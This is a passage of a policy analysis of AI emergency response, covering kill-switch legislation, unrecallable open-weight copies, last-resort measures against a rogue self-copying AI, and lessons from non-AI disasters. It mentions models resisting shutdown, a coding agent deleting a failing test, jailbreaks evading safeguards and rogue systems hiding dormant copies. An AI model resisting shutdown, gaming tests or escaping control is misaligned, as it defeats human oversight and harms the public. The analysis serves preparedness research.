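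The June case is a worse fit because the emergency power applies only once an incident has occurred, and in June there was only a risk of one. Amazon's researchers had found wording that got past Fable 5's safeguards, but nobody had shown that the model had hidden anything, resisted a shutdown or caused mass harm. If a model would help anyone design a pathogen on request, the Secretary might have to wait for a covered incident before ordering its withdrawal, unless officials could stretch the definition of loss of control to include a jailbreak.

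### Reports, appeals and fines

A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it, the same as California's ordinary deadline. That works badly with an emergency power, because the Secretary can't order anything until someone in government knows what has happened. Victims, journalists or intelligence agencies might tell officials sooner, but an emergency law shouldn't depend on them.

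Once an order arrives, the company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Officials must then check that it has, for example by inspecting the site. These are good requirements because they would stop a company from deleting the model that investigators need to study, and would give users a better explanation than most of them got in June.

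A company that disagrees has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't decide within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill gives the court no deadline. It also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one, although a good contingency plan specifies both.

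Breaking the rules could cost up to $2 million a day, and violating the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. For a company that earns $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, the higher fine would be ruinous. For one that earns $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, it would take a fifth of the day's revenue. If the whole business depended on the model, paying the fine could be cheaper than obeying the order. The EU's maximum for the second company would be

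0.03 × $36.5 billion ≈ $1.1 billion,

which equals 55 days of the highest American fine. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, so the fine is not the only pressure on the company. But a fine that rises with revenue would be a better match for the incentive to keep a dangerous model running.

### The proposals of November 2026

California returned to the idea of a kill switch after the summer's incidents. In September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety plans, reviving part of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The plans, released on 18 November, would require companies to develop independently verified procedures for shutting down their models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting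 even stronger* (2026). The state could order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency" and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. It would also set baseline safety standards and expand incident reporting.

The legislature has not yet passed these recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

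The day after California's announcement, three members of Congress released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with fines for violations. Jacobs described a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That wording could allow an order before any incident, whereas the Kill Switch Act requires a covered incident to have occurred. The bill is still at an early stage, with a discussion draft published by its sponsors on 2 December.

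*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the draft SAFE AI Act with two other new bills, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, and judges it the strongest of the three. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models took unintended actions against other people. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures would wait 18 months. During that period, officials could stop a model but would lack most of the testing and oversight that would help them decide when to do so.

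| Proposal | Who could order action | Trigger | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Introduced in July |
| California's recommendations | The state | An emergency | Awaiting legislation |
| SAFE AI Act | Secretary of Commerce | A serious and immediate danger | Discussion draft |

It is uncertain whether Congress will pass AI safety legislation. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks on a bipartisan Senate bill had stalled by late September.

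### Why do some responses need a government?

A developer controls little beyond its own servers and accounts. It can't search a laboratory, arrest someone who is making a pathogen, or tell hospitals which symptoms to look for. It also can't make its competitors act. If attackers find a request that works on every leading model and one company withdraws its model, they can switch to another company's. A government could order all of the companies to block the request at the same time. Governments also have secret intelligence about who is using a model and why.

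A government can count losses that a developer ignores, so an official with the power to order a pause could do so at a much lower probability of disaster than the developer would. The power would also help if a company's managers refused to act, or if intruders controlled the systems the company needed to respond.

One proposed incident regime for the United States combines notice to the government within 24 hours with emergency containment. Each achieves little without the other, because officials need the power to act and can't use it well if they learn of an incident two weeks late. A company will rarely understand an incident after one day, so the first notice should briefly state what happened, which model was involved, whether the harm is continuing and who might be affected next. A fuller report can follow. Officials should expect many first notices to be partly wrong, as OpenAI's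 first explanation of why its agents acted as they did was.

Governments' existing plans for cyberattacks may not suit AI incidents, although reusing them would be simpler. Those plans assume an outside attacker, a victim who wants to cooperate, and a software flaw that someone can patch. In an AI incident, the cause may be the developer's own product. There may be no reliable patch for behaviour that a model learned in training, and the model may respond differently to the same request each time. The harm may also occur outside computing. If a chatbot has given someone instructions for a pathogen, the government needs epidemiologists more urgently than network engineers.

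This argument shows that cyber plans are incomplete, but it doesn't justify discarding them. For Hugging Face, the break-in was a cyberattack, and its staff contained it with ordinary methods such as replacing passwords and rebuilding machines. OpenAI had the less familiar task of finding every copy of a model and deciding whether any was safe to run. A government could keep its cyber plan for containing break-ins and add a section on finding and assessing models, with people on call who know how to evaluate them. The Kill Switch Act would give the work to a cybersecurity agency, which would need to hire people with that expertise.

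### China's emergency system

China, by contrast, has added AI to an emergency system that already covers floods, epidemics and industrial accidents. Under its emergency law, officials sort most kinds of emergency into four levels of severity. Local governments usually respond first, and higher levels of government take over when an event is too large for local officials to control.

The deadlines are also much shorter. Cybersecurity rules that took effect in November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a relatively serious incident, and other network operators four hours. An AI company would have to report such an incident while its staff were still investigating it. The separate guide for generative AI services helps companies decide how severe an incident is.

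The main advantage is that responsibility is already assigned, so an official who receives a report doesn't have to search for a legal power, as American officials did in June. But a general emergency system doesn't give officials the technical knowledge to judge whether a model is dangerous or whether a repair has worked. Very short deadlines may also produce reports with little information. And where officials punish people who report bad news, a company may classify an incident one level lower so that it doesn't have to call them.

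### Abuse, vague triggers and mistakes

An official who can withdraw a company's main product can use that power for other purposes, such as punishing a critic or helping a competitor. As safeguards, the Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, choose a proportionate action and report to Congress. The company can also go to court. The consultation is a weak check because all three officials normally serve the same president. The report to Congress is a stronger one, although the bill sets no deadline for it.

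None of these safeguards applies when officials threaten a company or suggest that it withdraw a model voluntarily, because there is no order for a court to review. Such requests can be useful, and the June dispute might have ended better if Anthropic had agreed to one. A law could allow them but require officials to put each request in writing and tell Congress within a few days.

Vague triggers make emergency powers easier to abuse and complicate decisions even for officials acting honestly. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that no one can measure California's "emergency" or the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger", so whoever holds the power will have to decide under pressure what the term means. That criticism is based on official summaries, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Newsroom America, praised California's full report for its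 detailed guidance on emergency shutdowns.

The Kill Switch Act shows that precise triggers also have problems. Its threshold of ten deaths is clear but comes too late, and "loss of control" could include almost any disobedience. For example, a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is pursuing a goal that its operator did not intend. If that happened in one session out of 100,000, a company running 10 million sessions a day would have 100 covered incidents to report daily. A better trigger would require both a level of harm and an observable event, such as a model gaining access to another organisation's systems without permission. Officials could keep a general power for unforeseen cases, with a shorter time limit and a higher burden of proof.

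Mistakes are likely even when everyone acts in good faith, because officials will often have to decide within hours, using evidence from people with something to gain. It is still safer to let officials act first and require them to justify the order soon afterwards than to have a judge review the evidence before the order takes effect. If an intruder's reach doubles every two hours, it would double 24 times during a two-day hearing.

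Under the Kill Switch Act, if a company appeals at the last moment and gets no reply, its request would fail after seven days. If a mistaken shutdown cost customers $10 million a day, they would lose $70 million by then, and the order would still be in force. If the order expired after 72 hours unless a judge extended it, the loss would be $30 million. This limit would add little risk when the danger was real, because a judge who saw good evidence could extend the order before it expired. The extension should also state what the company has to fix, and who will test the repair, before the model can return.

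## Which harms can no plan undo?

An emergency order to a developer cannot restrict copies of a model's weights that other people already hold. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep control over who can use a model and to take particular care with partners who have access to the weights.

### Copies that nobody can recall

If a carmaker recalls and repairs 99 per cent of its cars with faulty brakes, it removes about 99 per cent of the danger. Copies of a model are different. If 1,000 people have a copy and 990 of them agree to delete it, any of the other ten can make another thousand. The recall works only if everybody complies. If each person did so with an independent probability of 99 per cent, the chance of complete success would be

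0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 23,000.

A theft of model weights starts with fewer copies. Police who catch the thief on the first day might seize the only copy, but they could never be sure there were no others. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends better protection of the weights as part of emergency preparation.

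Open-weight models are now ordinary business software. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million public models, and developers have built over 170,000 from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to the Chinese news report *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (凤凰网, 2026). In a developer survey for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79 per cent used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open models processed 56 per cent of the text passing through Vercel's AI Gateway in August, their first majority there.

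None of these figures shows how many copies are running. Vercel's gateway connects developers to many companies' models, so its figures leave out all copies on private machines and customers who deal directly with a model's developer. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the use of open models, relies mainly on download counts from Hugging Face, but one download can lead to thousands of working copies or to none.

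Chinese models make up 41 per cent of Hugging Face's downloads, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published an investigation into American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, that use such models. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

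The chairs' foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), applies the years and the billions only to earlier foreign technology, such as Huawei's network equipment, though the chairs fear that AI will follow the same pattern. They write that replacing an AI model "can take months of work". Finding the model may be harder, because a company can download it, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Work that takes one company months could easily take a whole country years if it has no list of where the models are, and the copies in other countries would still remain.

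Open models also limit how long a restriction on a hosted model is useful. In September an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee adds that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by an average of about four months on general tests. Withdrawing a dangerous model may therefore give the world a few months to prepare, though a particular ability could take more or less time to appear in an open model.

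### What stays lost after a perfect response

In the damage model, the initial loss can be any share of the total harm, from none to all of it. Three invented incidents illustrate this range, and staff take ten hours to stop each one.

| Incident | Loss after ten hours | Loss with an instant response | Share that no response could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hijacked agent sends 1,000 fraudulent messages an hour | 10,000 messages | None | None |
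| A clinic's chatbot publishes 5,000 patient records at once, then 1,000 an hour | 15,000 records | 5,000 records | One third |
| A model gives a user a complete pathogen design | One design | One design | All |

Responding in one hour instead of ten cuts the clinic's leak from 15,000 records to 6,000. An immediate response would protect only another 1,000, because 5,000 are lost at the start. The clinic can reduce that initial loss only by changing beforehand what the chatbot can reach. If the chatbot could open no more than 100 records at a time, the initial loss would be 100.

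A clinic can't undo a leak of its patients' diagnoses. A bank can cancel a leaked card number within minutes, but a patient can't replace a diagnosis, and deleting the clinic's file doesn't remove the copies strangers have made. The clinic can still warn patients that someone may try to blackmail them.

Dangerous knowledge is even harder to contain. The person who has it can use it again or pass it on without losing it, and might wait years before doing either. Police may find the user who asked for the pathogen design, but they can't make that person forget it. A response also can't undo a death and can only prevent further ones.

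### When attacks are faster than people

In other cases a quick response could prevent most of the loss, but people may not act quickly enough. The criminals who started with a single stolen token took control of their victim's cloud systems in about three hours, while OpenAI's staff needed 5.6 hours after an alert to start stopping their test.

Thapa and colleagues propose judging AI systems in critical infrastructure partly by the time between detecting a problem and containing it. This measure is useful because operators can compare it with the speed of an attack, but it leaves out the time before anyone notices the problem, which can be much longer.

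Suppose that an attack takes three hours, that staff need one hour to stop it, and that somebody reviews the alerts every eight hours. To stop the attack before it finishes, the review has to happen in the first two hours. If the attack can start at any time, the chance of that is

2 ÷ 8 = 25 per cent.

If AI makes the attack twice as fast, it takes an hour and a half, and the review has to happen in the first half hour. The chance falls to

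0.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 6 per cent.

Doubling the speed of the attack cuts the defenders' chance of responding in time by three-quarters. If the attack takes less than an hour, they have no chance, even if someone is watching the alerts continuously, because the response alone takes an hour.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends automatic circuit breakers, similar to the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange, for accidents that develop faster than people can decide what to do. They suit cases such as AI agents competing for electricity or money until the supply runs out, because cutting the connection between the agents ends the problem.

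Gruetzemacher recommends a different approach against an AI system that deliberately resists control. Such a system can adapt to each measure, so the response has to escalate in stages, and people have to authorise the drastic ones. This process is slow, and the cases that require it are those where delay would do the most harm.

Automatically stopping an AI system can also be dangerous. A power grid has to keep running while its operators investigate, so the circuit breaker for its AI system should switch to a fallback instead of just stopping the AI.

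### Harm that sets off no trigger

A response can't begin until someone knows something is wrong. A harm is most likely to go unnoticed when it is small in each place and spread over many places.

Suppose 500 benefits offices each decide 1,000 claims a month and wrongly reject 20 of them, or 2 per cent. They start using an AI system that raises the error rate to 2.1 per cent. Each office now wrongly rejects about 21 claims a month, but chance alone often moves the number by four or five, so no manager would notice one more. Across all the offices, the system wrongly rejects 500 extra people every month. This raises the total from 10,000 to 10,500, whereas chance would normally move it by only about 100.

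Somebody who saw all the records could therefore detect the problem in the first month, but only if they knew the error rate from before the offices adopted the system and had an independent way to tell which rejections were wrong. A plan can't supply either afterwards. Keeping 50 offices on the old method for a year would provide the comparison, but it would delay any benefit there.

A serious mistake can also go unnoticed when it resembles normal work. Thapa and colleagues describe an invented case in which an attacker tampers with documents used by an electricity company's AI assistant. The assistant then recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a hurried operator accepts it because it seems to follow procedure. Other software reuses the wrong information, which puts stress on neighbouring systems and delays the repair. An alarm for intruders or forbidden commands might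 not go off, because an authorised employee gave the order.

When people notice a harm, they may not be able to tell which model caused it. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise run by the American research organisation RAND, participants acted as senior US officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they needed to know who or what was responsible in order to shape the international response. Even in ordinary cases, renamed models are harder to identify. If researchers discovered a dangerous flaw in one Qwen model, companies using products built on it might not know they were affected. The House committee chairs recommend an AI bill of materials, a list of the AI components in each product, but companies would have to write these lists before a flaw was discovered.

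### An AI system that spreads by itself

The most extreme case is an AI system that copies itself onto other people's computers around the world and keeps running there. In experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. The break-in at Hugging Face was far less serious because OpenAI could still stop its agents by ending the test that ran them.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examined three last resorts. It considered only measures that could work worldwide and that the United States might be able to take alone at short notice.

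One is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages computers and power networks. A single explosion produces a strong enough pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions.

The pulses could destroy much of the electricity supply that people would need to survive and fight back. Other nuclear powers might mistake the launches for an attack and retaliate. The AI system might also survive, because buildings weaken the pulse. Metal siding on a windowless building reduces it tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. Nobody can find out how well the method works without setting off a pulse.

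Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the copies to spread and coordinate. It would also disrupt banks, traffic control, emergency services and factories. Vermeer considered three ways to do it:

- **Disable the domain name system**, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are based in the United States, so this may be the most practical method. But other computers keep copies of the directory that would last for about a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.
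- **Stop the largest network operators from directing traffic.** Most of them are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI system might find routes through smaller networks.
- **Disconnect cables and exchange points**, the buildings where networks meet. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points, as well as satellites and private cables.

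Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI system. People would then have to find and delete every copy without using the internet to coordinate. Gruetzemacher warns that copies could lie dormant on scattered devices and reactivate when the internet returns, so reconnecting too early could restart the emergency.

The remaining option is to fight the rogue system with other AI programs. Some would copy themselves widely to use up the computing power it needs, while others would hunt for it and delete it. These programs would damage less infrastructure than the other options, and Vermeer considers them relatively more likely to work, though still highly speculative. A hunter could be given whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to steal computing power. However, a hunter restricted enough to stay under human control might be too weak to win, and a less restricted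 one could become a second rogue system.

Combining the options would help only if they were used in the right order. Vermeer suggests releasing the AI programs before shutting down the internet. If the internet were shut down first, the programs couldn't reach the machines they needed to search.

The study concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, so preventing the situation matters most. It left out more local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would do much less damage if anyone could identify the right machines. This conclusion therefore applies to a system that has already spread worldwide or is about to. Governments that agreed on a joint response in advance would also have options that a country acting alone would not.

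### What other people can still save

Many of these harms can still become smaller after the developer has run out of useful actions, because other people can act.

| Harm | What others can still do | What they need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes or steals a model that is good at cyberattacks | Repair the software weaknesses it could exploit | Early warning, and a quick way to install repairs |
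| A user obtains a pathogen design | Check orders for synthetic DNA; detect an outbreak; make vaccines | Screening rules, laboratories and spare production capacity |
| An agent deletes or corrupts files | Restore them | Backups that the agent can't reach |
| Private data leaks | Replace passwords and card numbers; warn people about fraud | Up-to-date contact details |
| A system makes small errors in many places | Find and correct the wrong decisions | Shared records, and an error rate from before the system arrived |

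A few months can be valuable when software needs repair. Suppose a hosted model finds a weakness in a common program, and each month half of the machines still at risk install the repair. If open models can find the same weakness after two months, a quarter of the machines are still exposed. If they take five months, only about 3 per cent are. According to 凤凰网, leading open models trail closed ones by two to five months, so an early warning could keep a widespread attack to a minor one, but only if the developer tells the software's makers at once.

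A vaccine can greatly reduce the deaths from an outbreak, but scientists may need months to develop one, and people will die in the meantime. A vaccine that already exists for a related disease, or a factory that can quickly switch to making a new one, may save more lives than anything an AI company does after a pathogen's design has left its servers.

Gruetzemacher makes a similar case for food stocks, medicine supplies and backup power. They would help people survive an emergency shutdown of networks or electricity, and so make leaders more willing to order one. Other preparations could prevent some situations from becoming hopeless, such as physical switches that let people turn off a power station when they can no longer control it through software. These measures also help in storms and ordinary cyberattacks, so governments can justify paying for them even if they doubt that an AI system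 will ever escape.

Harms need stronger prevention when people can do less to limit the damage afterwards. Suppose an accident causes $1 billion of damage if nobody responds, and society will accept an average loss of $1 million a year. If the developer and others can avert 90 per cent of the damage, each accident costs $100 million, so one every 100 years would be acceptable. If they can avert none of it, only one every 1,000 years would be acceptable, and prevention has to work ten times better. For a pandemic or an AI system that nobody can stop, the limit should be stricter than this average suggests.

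The strictest precautions therefore belong before steps that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights or giving a partner a copy. Before publishing, the developer should test the model with its safeguards removed, since anyone who downloads it can remove them cheaply, and compare the results with what existing open models can do. If the model adds a dangerous ability, the developer can first offer it only as a hosted service and use the delay in publishing to help others prepare.

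A model that mainly translates or summarises documents should pass such a test easily, and its users benefit because nobody can withdraw it.

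## Do plans work when they are used, and does rehearsal help?

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software fault. The faulty trading lasted about 45 minutes, and Knight's staff made the fault worse while trying to fix it.

Knight Capital's trading failure began when a technician put new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent the firm's orders to exchanges, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock market regulator. The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code used a signal that had once switched that function on. When customers' orders arrived with that signal, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth kept sending out orders long after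 it had filled the customers' requests, because Knight had moved the counter that used to stop the old function, and it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

Staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had the old function, so incoming orders now triggered it there too. If customers' orders were spread evenly across the servers, this step could have made the faulty trading up to eight times as fast. The SEC did not estimate how much of the loss this step caused.

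A rollback helps only if the previous version is safe, and at Knight it was the dangerous one. Knight had no incident procedures that made staff check this. The SEC concluded that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Each minute of trading cost about $10 million on average, so it would have been much cheaper to disconnect first and find the cause afterwards. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

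### A safety manoeuvre that dragged a pedestrian

Software can also take the wrong action, as people did at Knight. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped with her underneath. It then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet, according to the *Consent Order*, a settlement between Cruise and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA.

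The second movement was part of Cruise's plan for collisions. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the software's response depended on the type of impact. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. This time the software classified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over. When Cruise released the findings of outside investigators, it acknowledged that a map error had contributed, because the car was already in the outermost lane.

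The plan assumed that the software would correctly identify what the car had hit, and it left no time for anyone to check. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence. The car began to pull over about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. It was already moving when remote staff in Arizona connected, within five seconds of the impact.

The rule for acting shows why staying still was the better default. Suppose that blocking a lane until a remote operator has looked costs $1,000, and that driving on with somebody under the car causes $10 million of further harm. Staying still is worthwhile if the chance that somebody is there is above

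1,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. After a collision with something the software can't identify, the chance is surely higher than that. An automatic response should be the one that does least harm if the diagnosis is wrong, such as freezing a hijacked AI agent's session.

Cruise's staff also had a written plan, and they didn't follow it. Koopman reports that they considered the response playbook "too manually intensive". Twenty minutes after the crash, the incident team rated it as minor, and they took about two hours to raise the rating to major. The remote staff had seen and heard what happened, but they were contractors in another state. The crisis team in San Francisco didn't learn of the dragging until 3:45 the next morning, when a Cruise director looked up the Arizona centre's data. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that anyone working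 for Cruise had done so.

### Fantasy documents

Knight had no plan for such an incident, and Cruise's staff set theirs aside. A plan can also fail because the people following it find nothing in it that they can do. The sociologist Lee Clarke calls such plans "fantasy documents" in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*. They promise more than anyone can deliver and leave out what experts already know, so they reassure the public but can't guide a response. Clarke developed the idea in his 1999 book *Mission Improbable*, after studying the Exxon Valdez oil spill.

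The Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. Alyeska, a company owned by seven oil firms, was responsible for the immediate response. Its plan was 248 pages long, and about two-thirds of those pages were maps and equipment lists. Two pages detailed a spill of 8.4 million gallons, which Alyeska called "highly unlikely" and included only because state regulators insisted. Clarke, in *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*, compared the plan's assumptions with what happened.

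| | Alyeska's plan for a large spill | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | 5 knots | Calm for two days, then about 60 knots |
| Floating barriers around the ship | Within 5 hours | After about 35 hours |
| Chemicals to disperse the oil | No estimate of when they would arrive | 4,000 gallons on hand, when the spill needed nearly 500,000 |
| Coordination | All agencies work together without misunderstandings | Nobody was willing to make important decisions alone |

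The barge for carrying the barriers was empty because Alyeska was about to replace it, and reloading it caused a ten-hour delay. Alyeska's planners predicted that crews would recover 65 per cent of the oil, from the sea and the shore. Clarke later wrote that no response to a spill on open water had ever recovered even 20 per cent. The planners had applied methods that work for a small spill in sheltered water to a large one, with little change. They assumed lighter winds for the large spill than for the small one.

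The water was calm for the first two days, and slow decisions wasted that time. Some people involved therefore thought that the plan was basically sound and that Alyeska had carried it out badly. But the company had less than 1 per cent of the chemicals it needed, and faster decisions would not have supplied the rest.

Alaska's environmental regulator had approved the plan. Regulators had also approved flawed plans before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico two decades later. SEJ's *Lawmakers Attack Plans Oil Companies Had in Place* describes a congressional hearing on five oil companies' spill plans, all written by the same contractor. Three listed the phone number of a scientist who had died in 2005. Four discussed protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf.

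Such mistakes are easy to spot, but correcting the phone number wouldn't have made the plans work. A better test is to take each action that the plan promises and ask for evidence:

- How much of everything it needs (people, tools, computing power, permissions) is available tonight, and how much would a bad incident require?
- Has anybody done this before on the same scale?
- What happens if one convenient assumption is false, for example because the incident lead is unreachable?
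- Who could prove the promise wrong, and have they tried?

The first of these questions is often a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that an AI company's plan promises that staff will read every suspicious session before the service returns, and that the service will return within eight hours. If an incident leaves 10,000 suspicious sessions and each takes ten minutes to read, the work takes

10,000 × 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 1,667 hours.

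Five reviewers working eight hours a day would need 42 days, so the date promised in the plan is unrealistic. The company could hire more reviewers, rely on software for most of the reading or promise a later date.

Many of the public safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored would fail this test before any calculation, because saying that a company "may consider" a pause is not a commitment that anyone could check.

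Clarke studied plans after they had failed, which weakens his evidence. A plan that looks absurd after a disaster may have looked ordinary before it, and researchers rarely examine poor plans that nobody had to use. Clarke also thought parts of the Alaskan plans were good. Even an unrealistic plan can contain a useful contact list if somebody checks the phone numbers.

### Does having a plan encourage risk-taking?

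A fantasy document may do more harm than leaving people unprepared if it also makes them less careful. The economic argument comes from Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*. They distinguished spending that reduces the size of a loss, which they called self-insurance, from spending that reduces its probability, which they called self-protection. A contingency plan is a form of self-insurance, while prevention is self-protection. What a company gains from prevention is

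fall in probability × size of the loss,

so anything that makes the loss smaller also makes prevention less valuable.

Suppose that an accident would cost a company $100 million and has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year. A new safeguard would cost $600,000 a year and halve that chance. Without a contingency plan, the safeguard saves an average of

0.01 × $100 million = $1 million a year,

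and the company buys it. If a plan halves the loss to $50 million, the safeguard saves only $500,000 a year and is no longer worth its price.

| | Chance of an accident each year | Loss per accident | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard, no plan | 1% | $100 million | $1 million |
| Plan that works, no safeguard | 2% | $50 million | $1 million |
| Plan that fails, no safeguard | 2% | $100 million | $2 million |

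If the plan works, the average loss stays the same but accidents happen twice as often. That may be a reasonable trade-off when the damage can be repaired, and a cheap plan would save money overall. If the plan doesn't work, the company has given up a good safeguard for nothing, and the average loss doubles. The company may never notice its mistake, because with a 2 per cent chance of an accident each year, it would expect to wait 50 years for one.

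This reaction is not inevitable. Ehrlich and Becker showed that insurance can encourage prevention if insurers charge lower-risk customers less. The mutual insurance club that O'Brien and colleagues proposed for AI developers could set its fees that way. A regulator could also bar companies from using a contingency plan to justify weakening any other safeguard, as nuclear industry rules already do. A company that understands its plan has no reason to spend less on preventing harms that nobody can reduce afterwards, such as the theft of a model.

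The evidence that people behave this way is mixed, and the best-known studies are about driving. Peltzman (1975), in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, argued that American drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, cancelling out the lives saved. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, found that seat belt laws reduced deaths and found no significant evidence that drivers took more risks. These findings may not apply well to companies, which calculate costs more deliberately than drivers do and can pass much of the harm on to others.

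Clarke reports that the US Coast Guard steadily reduced its ability to monitor ships near Valdez, Alaska, in the years before the oil spill there, and that people he interviewed often described the organisations involved as complacent. The approved contingency plan may have contributed to this complacency, but tight budgets or years without a major spill could also have caused it. Contingency plans could plausibly make AI companies complacent too, but nobody has measured this effect. An auditor could look for it by checking whether managers cite the plan when they approve a weaker safeguard.

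### What exercises have shown

Rehearsal might correct both problems by showing managers what their plan can't do. Hospitals have studied this more than most organisations. *Effectiveness of Hospital Staff Mass-Casualty Incident Training Methods* (Hsu et al., 2004) reviewed 21 studies, most of them about disaster drills, and concluded that drills help staff learn the procedures and reveal problems in areas such as command, communication and patient flow. Most of the studies had significant design weaknesses, and there was too little evidence on other methods, including tabletop exercises, to support recommendations. A later review, *What Is the Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?* (Skryabina et al., 2017), found that exercises mainly improved participants' knowledge and confidence and helped them discover gaps in the plan.

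Those are real benefits, but they don't necessarily mean that more patients are saved. A nurse who feels more confident after a drill may not act faster in a disaster. Large disasters are too rare for most hospitals to learn whether their drills save lives, and comparisons between hospitals are hard to interpret because those that rehearse often may also be better run in other ways.

The Deepwater Horizon disaster allows a rough comparison of rehearsed and unrehearsed plans within one organisation. The rig held regular fire drills, which probably saved some lives, according to *Contingency Planning*, an article on the lessons of the spill. There appear to have been no full-scale tests of the plans for a worst-case spill. The evacuation went better than the effort to stop the leak, but rehearsal explains only part of the difference, because people already knew how to evacuate a rig, while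 nobody had the technology to contain a leak a mile below the surface once the main safety device had failed. A full-scale test could have revealed before drilling began that this technology was missing, although it could not have supplied it.

Exercises can also cause incidents. Knight Capital tested its disaster recovery system over a weekend in October 2011. On the Monday, one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data to set prices, which cost the company nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and changed the system involved. It did not consider whether its other systems could also send out faulty orders, and one of them did so ten months later. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing only the exact problem that occurred. An AI company that uses fake passwords or simulated attacks in a drill needs a way to find and remove them afterwards,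 and its review should cover similar weaknesses in other systems.

AI exercises have so far mostly been discussions, as in RAND's *Infinite Potential*. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, held a four-hour tabletop exercise on AI incidents in June 2024 with more than 50 experts from government and industry. The discussions contributed to the agency's guide on sharing information about such incidents, published in January 2025. Neither exercise measured whether participants would stop a real incident sooner.

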